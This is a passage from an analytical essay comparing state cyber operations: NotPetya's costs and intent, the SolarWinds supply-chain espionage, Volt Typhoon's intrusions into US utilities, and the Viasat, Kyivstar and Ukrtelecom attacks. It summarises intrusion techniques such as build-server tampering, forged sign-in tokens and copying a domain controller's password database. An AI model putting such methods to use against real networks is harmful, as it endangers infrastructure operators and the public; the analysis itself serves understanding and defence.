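Maschmeyer writes that NotPetya cost Ukraine about 0.5 per cent of its GDP in 2017, and counts this measurable effect as a small shift in the balance of power. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces the figure through a Ukrainian news site, which Maschmeyer cited, to an Associated Press interview with the finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk. Danyliuk had offered it as his boldest assumption, and no method for calculating it seems to be public. Johansmeyer thinks the real loss could have been as low as $200 million.

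NotPetya also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and Home Credit bank. Johansmeyer estimates Russia's losses at $245 million. He applied the share of revenue that Maersk and Merck lost to Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, then kept a fifth of the result because neither Russian company had to stop its main business, though he admits that the fifth is arbitrary. Even if his estimate is right, the loss was under 0.02 per cent of Russia's GDP, so the attack did far more harm to Ukraine in proportion to its economy.

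Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and the White House promised "international consequences". In March, Washington imposed sanctions that covered the GRU's leadership, and in October 2020 the Justice Department indicted six GRU officers. Maschmeyer treats these as significant setbacks that Russia had not foreseen. But the sanctions were also a response to interference in the 2016 American election, and Johansmeyer sees no meaningful public response from victims outside the conflict.

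NotPetya did a lot of damage for six months' work, but Russia gained no known political concession from it. Ukraine kept to its pro-European course, and its association agreement with the European Union came fully into force on 1 September 2017, two months after the attack. Maschmeyer also found no sign that Russia had coordinated the attack with its military or diplomatic efforts.

### Accident or accepted consequence?

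No document or witness has revealed what the attackers expected, so it is unclear whether the damage abroad was a mistake. ESET, which had followed the group's earlier attacks, concluded in *TeleBots are back* (2017) that the attackers had underestimated how far the malware could spread and that it "went out of control". The infections at Rosneft and other Russian companies support this view, since it is hard to see why a Russian military unit would want them.

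Maschmeyer also cites BadRabbit, which Sandworm released in October 2017 using much of NotPetya's code. It needed a person to click on a fake software update, its encryption was reversible, and it hit only about 200 targets. These differences look like an attempt to correct a mistake, and Maschmeyer uses them to support his subversive trilemma, the claim that a cyber operation cannot be fast, intense and well controlled at once. Yet 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, so Sandworm either had not learned to protect Russian companies or did not prioritise protecting them.

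Others think the attackers hit foreign victims deliberately, to warn international companies that doing business in Ukraine is dangerous. Maschmeyer quotes this view but finds it poorly supported. Spreading the malware through M.E.Doc would have suited that aim, because it reached companies that pay tax in Ukraine, whatever their nationality. But if this was the aim, one would expect some companies to have left Ukraine, and nobody seems to have documented any that did.

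The attackers may have accepted the damage abroad without wanting it. For weeks before the attack, their backdoor could collect information from the companies it reached, so they had ample opportunity to notice that some were multinationals. They then released a worm that took passwords wherever it found them and destroyed data on every machine it could. Stuxnet also infected computers far from its target, but its makers had written it to do no damage there, and NotPetya's makers took no comparable care. They probably expected some foreign victims but misjudged how many there would be and how many would be Russian.

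## SolarWinds: wide access used narrowly

NotPetya's makers used software updates to get into Ukrainian companies and then destroyed whatever they could reach. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, also used software updates to gain access to as many as 18,000 organisations, but exploited only about a hundred of them. The updates were for Orion, a program from the Texan company SolarWinds that administrators use to monitor a network and manage the devices on it. According to Krebs on Security (2021), many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used Orion.

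The operation was espionage and had no known physical effect. It still matters for judging what states can do, because American officials argued that the SVR could have used the same access for disruption.

### Tampering with the build

Nobody knows exactly how the intruders got into SolarWinds. The company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely ways: exploiting a zero-day in another firm's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee. It rules out a known flaw that the company had failed to patch. The company's earlier *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019, but investigators later found that the intruders had been inside since January 2019 or earlier. They spent at least the nine months before October 2019 studying the company's internal systems and software development.

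In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion without the developers noticing. They made small, harmless changes to an update. The developers missed them, and SolarWinds sent the update to customers.

The working version was ready in February 2020. Programmers write software as source code, and a build server turns this into the finished program. The intruders left SolarWinds' stored source code alone, so a programmer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Instead, they put malware on the build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked:

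1. The malware checked every second whether the server was building Orion.
2. If so, it replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor.
3. When the build had finished, it put the original file back.

A failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause, so the intruders made sure their changes didn't break the build. The malware replaced the file only if it was exactly the version they had prepared for. The intruders also suppressed warnings their code might have produced, and gave themselves a way to stop the malware without interrupting a replacement halfway.

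Software companies digitally sign finished updates so that customers can tell whether anyone has altered them since. A signature doesn't protect against tampering that happens before the company signs. SolarWinds signed the altered version of Orion, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.

### Choosing victims before going in

Customers began to receive the backdoor, which investigators call Sunburst, in late March 2020. It did nothing for at least two weeks after installation, then tried to contact the attackers. A customer who tested the update for a few days would probably have seen nothing odd.

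Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that the attackers then spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools and servers for them. They probably started working by hand inside victims' networks in May. In June they removed the code that added Sunburst to new builds of Orion.

In each network they had chosen, the attackers used Sunburst to install a second tool based on Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to control computers remotely. They had Windows start this tool in a way that left no obvious connection to Orion, so a defender who found it might not find Sunburst. Microsoft infers that the attackers considered the Orion backdoor too valuable to lose.

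They also varied the second tool from machine to machine, including its file name, folder and the web domain it contacted. A defender who found one copy could not rely on the same features to find others on the network. Microsoft calls this variation "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". The attackers turned off event logging before intensive work on a machine and turned it back on afterwards.

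### Forged sign-in tokens

Much of what the SVR wanted was in email, which many organisations keep with a cloud provider. In a common arrangement, employees sign in to a server that their organisation runs. The server issues a token, a short digital statement of who the employee is, and signs it with a secret key. The cloud provider checks the signature and opens the mailbox without receiving the password.

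Intruders with administrators' rights on that server could steal the key and sign their own tokens. They could then enter the cloud service as any employee, without a password or a code from the employee's phone. Changing the employees' passwords would not have kept them out, so the organisation had to replace the key.

### From 18,000 to about a hundred

The published figures count different things, and reports at the time often confused them.

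| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Orion customers that SolarWinds notified | About 33,000 |
| Customers who downloaded an affected version | Up to 18,000 |
| Computer systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted, according to the US government | More than 16,000 |
| Organisations exploited further, according to the US government | About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies |
| Customers hacked through Sunburst, according to SolarWinds | Fewer than 100 |

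The figure of 33,000 comes from Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Some of the 18,000 never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where Sunburst could not contact the attackers. The SVR's choices therefore explain only part of the narrowing.

Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, gave the government's count of 109 victims in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* in February 2021. SolarWinds based its lower figure on a sample of records showing which internet addresses customers' servers had looked up. The two counts may cover different victims, because the attackers may have reached some of the 109 without using Orion. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* notes that the agency was also investigating ways in that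 did not involve Orion. Early reports had put the number of breached organisations above 250, according to SecurityWeek.

On the government's figures, the SVR exploited about one organisation for every 165 that downloaded the update, or 0.6 per cent.

### Why the SVR exploited so few

This is partly because the SVR collects intelligence, and most companies that use Orion have little to interest it. Neuberger said several of the nine agencies were of high interest to a foreign intelligence service. Many of the targeted companies were technology firms whose products could have let the attackers into more networks. But a spy service with access to much of the federal government and many of the largest American companies could surely have found more than 109 organisations worth spying on.

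The risk of exposure gave the attackers a reason to exploit far fewer networks than they could reach. All the victims had the same backdoor, so any victim that found it could end the whole operation. If each exploited victim had a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, independently of the others, the chance that none of 109 victims found it would be 0.995¹⁰⁹, or about 58 per cent. With 1,000 victims, it would be below 1 per cent. The real probabilities are unknown, but the operation did end this way, after the security company FireEye found the intruders in its own network.

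A shortage of skilled operators could have had the same effect. Each chosen network needed people to explore it, collect passwords and decide what to copy. Microsoft found that the attackers placed their second-stage tools on victims' machines between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, which is 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow. That looks like a team working office hours, which could handle only a limited number of networks at once. But no one has published a count of these operators, and Microsoft's estimate that 1,000 engineers worked on the attack doesn't show how many worked inside victims' networks. The unique tools are ambiguous evidence too, because the attackers may have generated the variations automatically.

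The removal of Sunburst in June fits all three explanations. Microsoft suggests the attackers had reached enough interesting targets by then. They may also have wanted to leave less evidence at SolarWinds, or they may have had more victims than they could handle.

The evidence for caution is the strongest, since the attackers took precautions at nearly every step, from the two-week delay to the separation of the two tools. The choice of victims supports the explanation that the SVR's aim limited how it used its access. A shortage of operators is plausible, but nobody has shown that the SVR left valuable networks alone for lack of staff.

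### What the intruders took

At SolarWinds, the intruders created and moved files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products, though it could not determine what was in several of them. They also read some employees' email and may have copied data from the customer portal. At Microsoft, the intruders used an internal account to view source code, according to TechTarget.

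Officials were vaguer about the federal agencies. Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network had probably been exposed, and that what the intruders got varied by agency. She had no dollar estimate of the damage. Some agencies may never know what they lost. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

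### Getting them out

CISA expected removing the intruders to be "highly complex and challenging". Neuberger said they had concentrated on the systems that manage users' identities, which are the hardest part of a network to clean. If defenders overlook one stolen key or one altered account, the intruders can return after everything else has been rebuilt.

The nine agencies had four weeks to clean their networks and then needed an independent review to confirm that the intruders were gone. Most had finished the review by 12 March 2021, and the others had until the end of the month, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). But GAO reported that some agencies were still working with CISA on their response in January 2022. By then they had finished responding to a separate attack on Microsoft's email servers,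 which became public three months after the SolarWinds breach.

Thousands of customers that the SVR had not exploited also had a backdoor on their networks and had to find out whether anyone had used it. SolarWinds spent months on its own investigation. It now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid notice.

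### The American response

On 15 April 2021 the US government formally blamed the SVR, with high confidence. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists the penalties. The Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. The government also expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington.

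Officials called this response "resolute but proportionate" and said some of it would remain unseen. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) described the sanctions as a "modest expansion" of those already in force. American institutions could still trade existing Russian bonds. The public measures were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is impossible to say how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds.

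### Was it worth it for Russia?

The SVR spent at least 16 months preparing the operation, from January 2019 to the start of manual work in May 2020. It then had about seven months inside its chosen victims' networks before SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December. By then, the SVR had already been reading SolarWinds' own email. NotPetya took only roughly six months to prepare, but Sandworm's operators could stop hiding once the destruction began, whereas the SVR's had to stay hidden throughout.

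When the operation was discovered, the SVR lost its Orion backdoor everywhere at once. Security companies published descriptions of its tools and ways to detect them, and US agencies published a list of software flaws the SVR used. Some of the loss was probably temporary. The SVR kept its skilled people, and the source code it may have copied could help it find flaws in other products.

Russia probably gained more than it lost. Months of access to nine federal agencies would be valuable to any intelligence service, the penalties were mild, and a hacking tool eventually loses its value anyway. But this judgment depends on what the SVR read and whether the Russian government used it, and outsiders know little about either.

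### Could the SVR have destroyed the networks instead?

In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the United States was punishing espionage that it also practises. An official replied that the SVR had gained the ability to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 systems. Neuberger had made a similar argument in February, saying that a compromise on this scale was more than a single case of espionage because it could become disruptive.

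Technically, they had a point. The attackers used Sunburst to install and run new programs on victims' computers, and they could have installed a wiper the same way. Sandworm had done much the same with M.E.Doc. But destroying only the computers that ran Orion would have done limited damage. Sixteen thousand computers is about half the number of workstations that Shamoon hit at Saudi Aramco, and most owners would have had to replace only a server or two.

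To do much more damage, the SVR would have needed a wiper that spread through each network by itself, as NotPetya did. An Orion server is a good place to start because it communicates with many other machines. If such a wiper had destroyed an average of 100 computers for each of the 16,000 systems, the total would have been 1.6 million, more than three times the highest estimate for NotPetya in Ukraine. That average is invented, and a real wiper would have failed in many networks, but the calculation shows how far the damage could have exceeded that of any attack on record.

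A mass attack would also have required the SVR to work quite differently. It had tailored its tools to individual machines and used them slowly. For a mass attack, it would have needed code that worked in thousands of unfamiliar networks, and it would have had to start almost everywhere at once, before the first victims could warn the others. The SVR would have lost its intelligence access that same day. It would have had little control over where the damage went, since Orion's customers and their branch offices were all over the world.

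Physical sabotage would have been harder still. Orion manages computer networks, so the attackers would not have learned from it how a particular power station or chemical plant works. Without that knowledge, they could at most have interrupted some services indirectly, as WannaCry did in English hospitals.

The investigations by SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Microsoft describe no wiper or preparation for one. In February 2021 Neuberger had not ruled out that the intruders had deleted or altered data, but an official statement quoted by TechTarget called the operation "an intelligence gathering effort". Any argument that the operation could have turned destructive therefore depends on what the SVR could have added, and it is much stronger for wiping data than for causing blackouts. The ratio of one in 165 is also a poor guide to how many victims a destructive attack would have had. The SVR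 kept the number low to protect a secret and perhaps to limit its operators' workload, and both concerns would have mattered much less to an attacker using a self-spreading wiper.

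## Volt Typhoon: Chinese access to US infrastructure

American officials believe that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, broke into water, power, transport and telecoms companies so that China could interrupt their services during a conflict, most likely one over Taiwan. By contrast, nobody found evidence that the SVR was preparing to destroy the networks it entered through SolarWinds. No one has shown that Volt Typhoon has ever interrupted the services of the companies it broke into.

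Microsoft publicly described Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. The group had been active since at least mid-2021, according to Cliffipedia's *Volt Typhoon*, and Microsoft thought it was prioritizing capabilities that would let China sabotage critical communications infrastructure. By February 2024, US agencies had concluded that the group's intrusions were part of a broader campaign.

### Why officials think it is not ordinary spying

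The agencies explained their reasoning in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries helped to write. They had confirmed intrusions into the office networks of organisations mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Victims were on the American mainland and in outlying territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. In The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*, Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, later said that the group concentrated on infrastructure around the US Navy, particularly on islands like Guam. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that serve larger ones or important places, like the water utility in the invented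 attack on a naval port.

The American agencies had "high confidence" that the group wanted to reach industrial equipment and disrupt it, partly because it did little once it had working accounts except explore the network and come back for fresh passwords. One would expect a spy to take documents and emails regularly. At one victim, the group probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years, and it had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years. Security companies that investigated the intrusions saw the same limited activity.

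The files the group took in one case included diagrams and documentation for control systems, relays and switchgear. In a press report reposted by SoylentNews, Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says of the group's work in 2025 that nothing it took was useful as intellectual property, and that everything it learned was useful only for disruption or destruction.

The agencies inferred the group's aim from its targets and behaviour, so they could be wrong. A military intelligence service might routinely collect a rival's infrastructure plans. In SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network*, Kevin Surace, chair of the security company Token, describes the group's main activity as long-term espionage. But a small water utility seems to have little information that would justify years of spying. For victims like that, the agencies are probably right that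 the group was preparing for disruption, though a state can prepare an attack without having decided to carry it out.

### Nine months inside a water utility

Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon relies on living off the land and rarely uses malware. CISA describes how this worked at an unnamed water and wastewater utility.

The intruders had an administrator's credentials. They connected through the utility's VPN, an encrypted link for reaching a network from outside, and opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user operate another computer from a distance. An administrator working from home might take the same steps.

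Over nine months they reached four important servers, including a file server and a domain controller, the kind of server that Maersk had such trouble replacing after NotPetya. A domain controller holds a database with every user's name and a scrambled version of every password. Windows locks this database while the server is running, but Volt Typhoon has a standard way around the lock:

1. The intruders have Windows make a snapshot of the disk, as an administrator might for a backup.
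2. They copy the database from the snapshot with another tool that comes with Windows.
3. They take the copy away and guess passwords on their own computers, scrambling each guess to see whether it matches.

If the guesses succeed, the intruders can log in as almost anyone. Simple security software that looks for malicious programs may find nothing, because the intruders have used only Windows tools, so defenders have to notice that the wrong person is using them. The group makes this harder by deleting selected log entries, and it may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. It does use some hacking tools, however. CISA found Mimikatz, the password collector that NotPetya used, and a program for opening hidden connections to the outside.

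The server of most interest to a saboteur managed the utility's virtual computers and sat next to its control systems. The intruders looked through the connections saved on it in PuTTY, a program for logging in to other machines. These included connections to water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices. CISA writes that the intruders "potentially" had access to all of these, but its account of the intrusion does not mention any commands sent to a pump or breaker. In one confirmed case, the group moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second.

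### The KV botnet and Silent Train

A login from China would look suspicious at an American utility even with the right password. Volt Typhoon therefore routes its traffic through hijacked devices so that it arrives from an ordinary American internet connection.

For about two years, Volt Typhoon used the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers and firewalls under one operator's control. The telecoms company Lumen, whose research team Black Lotus Labs discovered the botnet, says it had been running since the beginning of 2022 (Lumen, 2023). Lumen's *KV-botnet* explains that the devices formed chains that carried data for several Chinese state groups. Most were Cisco and NetGear routers so old that their makers no longer issued security updates, according to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre.

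The FBI disrupted the botnet in December 2023 and announced the operation a month later. Lumen also blocked the control servers on its own network. The part that carried data never really recovered. Another part, which scanned the internet for targets, was inactive for about fifteen days after Lumen's report and later grew to more than 1,500 devices, according to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*.

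By the time of the FBI's operation, the group was already building a replacement, which Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train and described on 28 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, the operators started a session from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hijacked devices in other countries, and reached the victim through one or more American devices. The route had up to six hops. Afterwards they removed their tools and restored the home routers to their original state. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the group could rebuild a chain "in less than two minutes", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

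| | KV botnet | Silent Train |
|---|---|---|
| In use from | Early 2022 | About November 2023 |
| Devices | Mostly outdated Cisco and NetGear routers | More than 27 classes, from home routers to company firewalls and servers |
| Route to the victim | Chains of persistently infected routers | Temporary chains of up to six hops, with sessions averaging about four hours |
| Public exposure | December 2023 | October 2026 |

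Temporary chains leave investigators much less to seize than a standing botnet does. But the group did not always use this method. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that from early 2025 the group kept hijacked company equipment for one to three months at a time.

The group also shifted its attacks to products that manage other equipment. Through Silent Train it exploited at least four zero-days in such products, and probably a fifth. The four confirmed ones were in Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. N-central manages computers for many customers at once, and the other three manage the connections between a company's offices. An intruder who controls such a product can already see the network and reach its machines, and so doesn't need the slow lateral movement of the water utility case.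 The SVR had chosen Orion for much the same reason.

The same infrastructure may have served more than one group. Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) describes how hackers Talos tracks as UAT-11473 exploited the Cisco flaw and stole the keys that encrypt traffic between an organisation's branches. Their targets included satellite services, defence technology firms and policy researchers. Talos found considerable overlap between the hackers' infrastructure and Silent Train, but IntelFusions' *Hackers planted key-stealing implant inside Cisco SD-WAN* (2026) points out that Talos does not claim the hackers are Volt Typhoon.

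### What Lumen's data can show

Lumen carries a large share of internet traffic and can recognise patterns in it. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how Horka's team had to follow many leads before it found a pattern it could reliably detect. But Horka warned that the findings "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", because the chains were so short-lived. Volt Typhoon also used other infrastructure for reconnaissance. For many of the targeted products, Lumen could not tell whether the hackers had used a zero-day or a known flaw.

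Lumen has notified hundreds of victims over three years. They include universities and IT firms as well as utilities, so the total doesn't measure how many the group could have disrupted. The group usually went after one to five organisations per session, so its targeting was selective.

The list of victims also weakens one of the arguments from 2024. Most of Silent Train's targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, all of which hold files useful for ordinary espionage. The targets were most often in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen interprets this as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific, but those states would also be obvious places to spy on the American military. Silent Train therefore shows that the group remained active and well resourced, but the older intrusions into utilities are better evidence of planned disruption.

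### Has the group been driven out?

In March 2024 the NSA's Rob Joyce said investigators were still finding victims and did not yet know the full extent of the campaign, according to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*. The agency sounded much more confident by mid-2025, when Kristina Walter, who ran its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a New York conference that the hackers had "really failed" to stay quietly in American networks. She said the agencies had worked out the group's methods and equipped companies to look for them, and that several infrastructure owners reported finding traces of the group after the 2024 advisory.

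Dragos gave a very different account in its next annual report. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, the company found that the group kept attacking American utilities throughout 2025. The hackers still took data from office networks, but they now also interacted directly with devices connected to industrial networks and stole sensor readings. Lee said the group was getting "inside the control loop". A second group, which Dragos calls Sylvanite, broke in first and handed over the access, sometimes exploiting a flaw within 48 hours of its publication. Lee also thinks some compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries will never be found, especially at water utilities, which he does not expect to develop the skills to look.

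China denies any involvement in the intrusions.

Walter and Lee may partly be talking about different things. The NSA may have removed the intruders it knew about in 2024, while the group broke in again or survived elsewhere. Leatherman spoke of forcing the hackers to pull back and change their methods, a more modest claim than saying they had failed. Both sides also stand to gain from their accounts, since the NSA was describing its own success and Dragos sells protection for industrial networks.

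Judging by the evidence published since, Walter's statement was too strong. Silent Train had already been running for well over a year when she made it. According to The Vanguard USA, two unnamed people told Nextgov that multiple utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon over roughly the year before October 2026. Lee's claim about sites that nobody will find is plausible but impossible to check. The total number of victims is unknown, and US officials say any figure is probably too low.

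### What an outage at many sites would take

Nobody has shown publicly that Volt Typhoon has the code or the detailed knowledge to shut down many utilities on the same day. A saved connection to a treatment plant gives an intruder access, but sabotage also requires engineering knowledge. An intruder seeking that knowledge would collect the sensor data and diagrams that Dragos and CISA describe.

The group also has to keep its access until it wants to use it. Suppose it has footholds in 100 utilities and each month loses 2 per cent of those it still has, because someone finds the intruders, resets the passwords or replaces a server. After five years without new break-ins, about 30 footholds remain. If the group can reach the controls at 40 per cent of those, and its commands work as planned at half of the sites it can reach, it can cause an outage at six. These rates are invented, and the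 group could replace its losses by breaking into two more utilities a month. But they suggest why it keeps returning to steal new passwords, and why the number of organisations it has entered is a poor guide to how many it could disrupt.

Volt Typhoon lives off the land using different stolen accounts at each victim, so finding it at one utility doesn't necessarily reveal it at the next. By contrast, all of the SVR's Orion victims had the same backdoor, so a single discovery exposed them all. Volt Typhoon's methods are similar enough across victims, however, that the 2024 advisory helped many owners at once.

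An attack on many utilities would have to begin everywhere at about the same time, as would a mass attack through Orion. Sandworm's operators opened breakers by hand at three Ukrainian distributors in 2015. Doing the same at dozens of utilities would require many more operators or software adapted to each site's equipment. The effect might still be brief, since the Ukrainian companies restored power within six hours. Losing water for an afternoon in six scattered American towns would not delay a fleet, but six failures around one port might if the base there lacked adequate reserves of its own.

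For an attacker who wants to delay American forces, wiping computers and disrupting communications look more practical than a coordinated blackout. With administrators' passwords, Volt Typhoon could run a wiper across an office network, as Shamoon's operators did at Saudi Aramco, which would be easier than sabotaging machinery. NotPetya stopped container terminals in New Jersey without damaging the cranes, and a similar attack on ports and freight companies could slow the movement of military supplies for days. Telecoms companies deliver their service through computer networks, so an intruder who controls the management system may be able to cut connections without knowing anything about pumps or turbines.

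### The value of an attack that has not happened

Espionage produces results much sooner, as another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, has shown. Montgomery (2026), a retired US rear admiral, told Congress that the group works for China's Ministry of State Security and broke into at least nine American telecoms and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. It compromised networks that support court-approved wiretaps and stole recordings of calls between senior officials. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* lists Lumen among the victims and reports that the group also spent almost a year inside National Guard networks. The FBI's Michael Machtinger estimates that its intrusions have affected more than 80 countries and calls the collection "indiscriminate", according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026). He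 adds that the group mostly got in through basic weaknesses rather than zero-days. Access to phone companies could in principle be used for disruption too, but Salt Typhoon has behaved like a spy, and China could use the stolen calls immediately.

Volt Typhoon's access to a water utility is of little use to China until there is a crisis. American officials think its main purpose is to slow a US military response and cause panic in the United States. If a war over Taiwan depended on the first few days, even a short delay could justify years of preparation. But cutting off American civilians' water would also be a large risk for China, because it might make the United States more willing to fight.

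The access might also be useful as a threat, by making an American president more reluctant to intervene, but only if the US knows about it. The group tried hard to stay hidden. When the US government exposed it, the threat became known, but China lost some of the access. Washington now has to plan for possible failures of services at home during a conflict. As long as China denies involvement, however, it can't openly say what it would attack or what would persuade it to hold back. It also can't prove that it can cause an outage without causing one, which would probably end its access at that site and put every other utility on alert. Nobody has shown that the threat has changed an American decision.

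The United States has spent more than three years searching for intruders in many separately owned systems, while China has had to replace a botnet and lost at least four zero-days. David Frederick, the NSA's assistant deputy director for China, does not expect such losses to end the campaign. "They're not going to be motivated to stop," he said in Breaking Defense's *NSA's China specialist*.

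## Attacks timed to military action: Viasat, Kyivstar and Caracas

China has not yet used Volt Typhoon's access in a war, but Russia and the United States have both combined hacking with military force. Russia did so when it invaded Georgia in 2008. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* reports that researchers saw networks of hijacked computers being prepared and then activated shortly before the first air strikes. Performance fell on about 35 per cent of Georgia's internet networks during the attacks, and the national bank suspended its electronic services for 11 days.

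More recent operations targeted communications and power more directly. Russian hackers cut off Viasat satellite internet in February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine, and wrecked the network of Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, in December 2023. In January 2026 parts of Caracas lost power while American forces captured Venezuela's president, though how much of the blackout hackers caused is disputed.

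### Viasat: satellite modems on the morning of the invasion

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband in Europe. The American company Viasat owns it, but in 2022 Skylogic, a subsidiary of the European operator Eutelsat, still ran the part of the network that the attackers hit. Staff can use a separate management network to send commands to large numbers of customers' modems at once.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance and moved laterally to the part of the management network that controls the customers' modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Without that data, the modems could no longer connect. Aerospace America notes that a Johns Hopkins University study and a researcher who examined one of the modems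 also concluded that the attackers had entered through the VPN.

Viasat's overview does not mention malware. But SentinelOne later analysed AcidRain, a wiper for modems and routers, and Viasat confirmed that it was consistent with the attack, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. The attackers may have used a management command to run AcidRain.

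Viasat's times suggest that the attack and the invasion began more or less together, though many accounts say the attack came an hour earlier. At 3:02 UTC, just after five in the morning in Kyiv and about when Russia launched its first missiles, modems inside Ukraine started flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. When staff forced the modems sending this traffic offline, others started sending it. More than an hour later, from about 4:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

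The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Most of the Ukrainian modems active in that part of the network went down. In Germany, thousands of wind turbines lost the satellite link their operators used to control them remotely, but they kept generating power, as the Polish ones did in 2025. Viasat says the attack did not affect the satellite or the government customers the company managed directly.

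Skylogic and Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but customers with disabled modems waited much longer. Viasat repaired some modems over the air and replaced others. It had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the time it published its account in March, and was still sending more. A factory reset would have fixed the old modems, but Viasat found it more efficient to send new ones.

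### Did the outage hurt Ukraine's army?

Ukraine's military was one of the network's customers, so the outage could have been disastrous in the first hours of an invasion by a much larger army. Early reports described a "massive loss of communications". Ukraine's security services later said the outage had not affected military operations, because troops could use other channels.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about connections that failed and the second is about how the failure affected the fighting. A government at war also has a reason to play down such damage. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, accepts the later statement. He thinks it fits the course of the fighting, in which he sees little measurable advantage for Russia. He is probably right, but the course of a whole campaign can't show whether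 some units had trouble reaching their commanders that morning.

Maschmeyer estimates that the operation took more than a year of intensive work, while most of the wipers Russia released at the same time took a few weeks at most. He considers it a good example of his trilemma because the attackers worked slowly and achieved a stronger effect but had poor control over who suffered. Many more customers lost service outside Ukraine than inside it. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia, and Maschmeyer thinks the damage abroad probably strengthened Western resolve. Given what Viasat found, he overstates the intensity a little when he calls the modems permanently disabled.

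### Kyivstar and the uses of an insider

The attack on Kyivstar in December 2023 cut off millions of customers, compared with tens of thousands for Viasat. Sandworm had planted destructive malware inside the company. Illia Vitiuk of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had been inside for months and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs. He described the result as "destroying the core of the network". Kyivstar took about a week to fully restore service.

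Vitiuk also said that Sandworm got in "through a company insider". Maschmeyer connects this with an earlier attack on Ukrtelecom, a large internet provider, in March 2022. That attack took only a month to prepare and cut off more than 80 per cent of the company's customers for almost 24 hours, with no damage outside Ukraine. It was fast, intense and well controlled, a combination that should not be possible under Maschmeyer's trilemma. The attackers managed it because they had the credentials of an employee in Russian-occupied territory. Attempts to disrupt Ukrtelecom remotely had achieved much less. How the attackers got the credentials is unclear, but Maschmeyer doubts that the employee gave them up willingly.

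He concludes that the trilemma survives, because access to an insider was a special opportunity that the invasion created. This is fair for Ukrtelecom, but it makes the trilemma harder to test. If every fast and well-controlled success turns out to have had special help, we need to know how often attackers can get it. Such help may not be rare, since states were bribing and blackmailing people long before they hacked computers.

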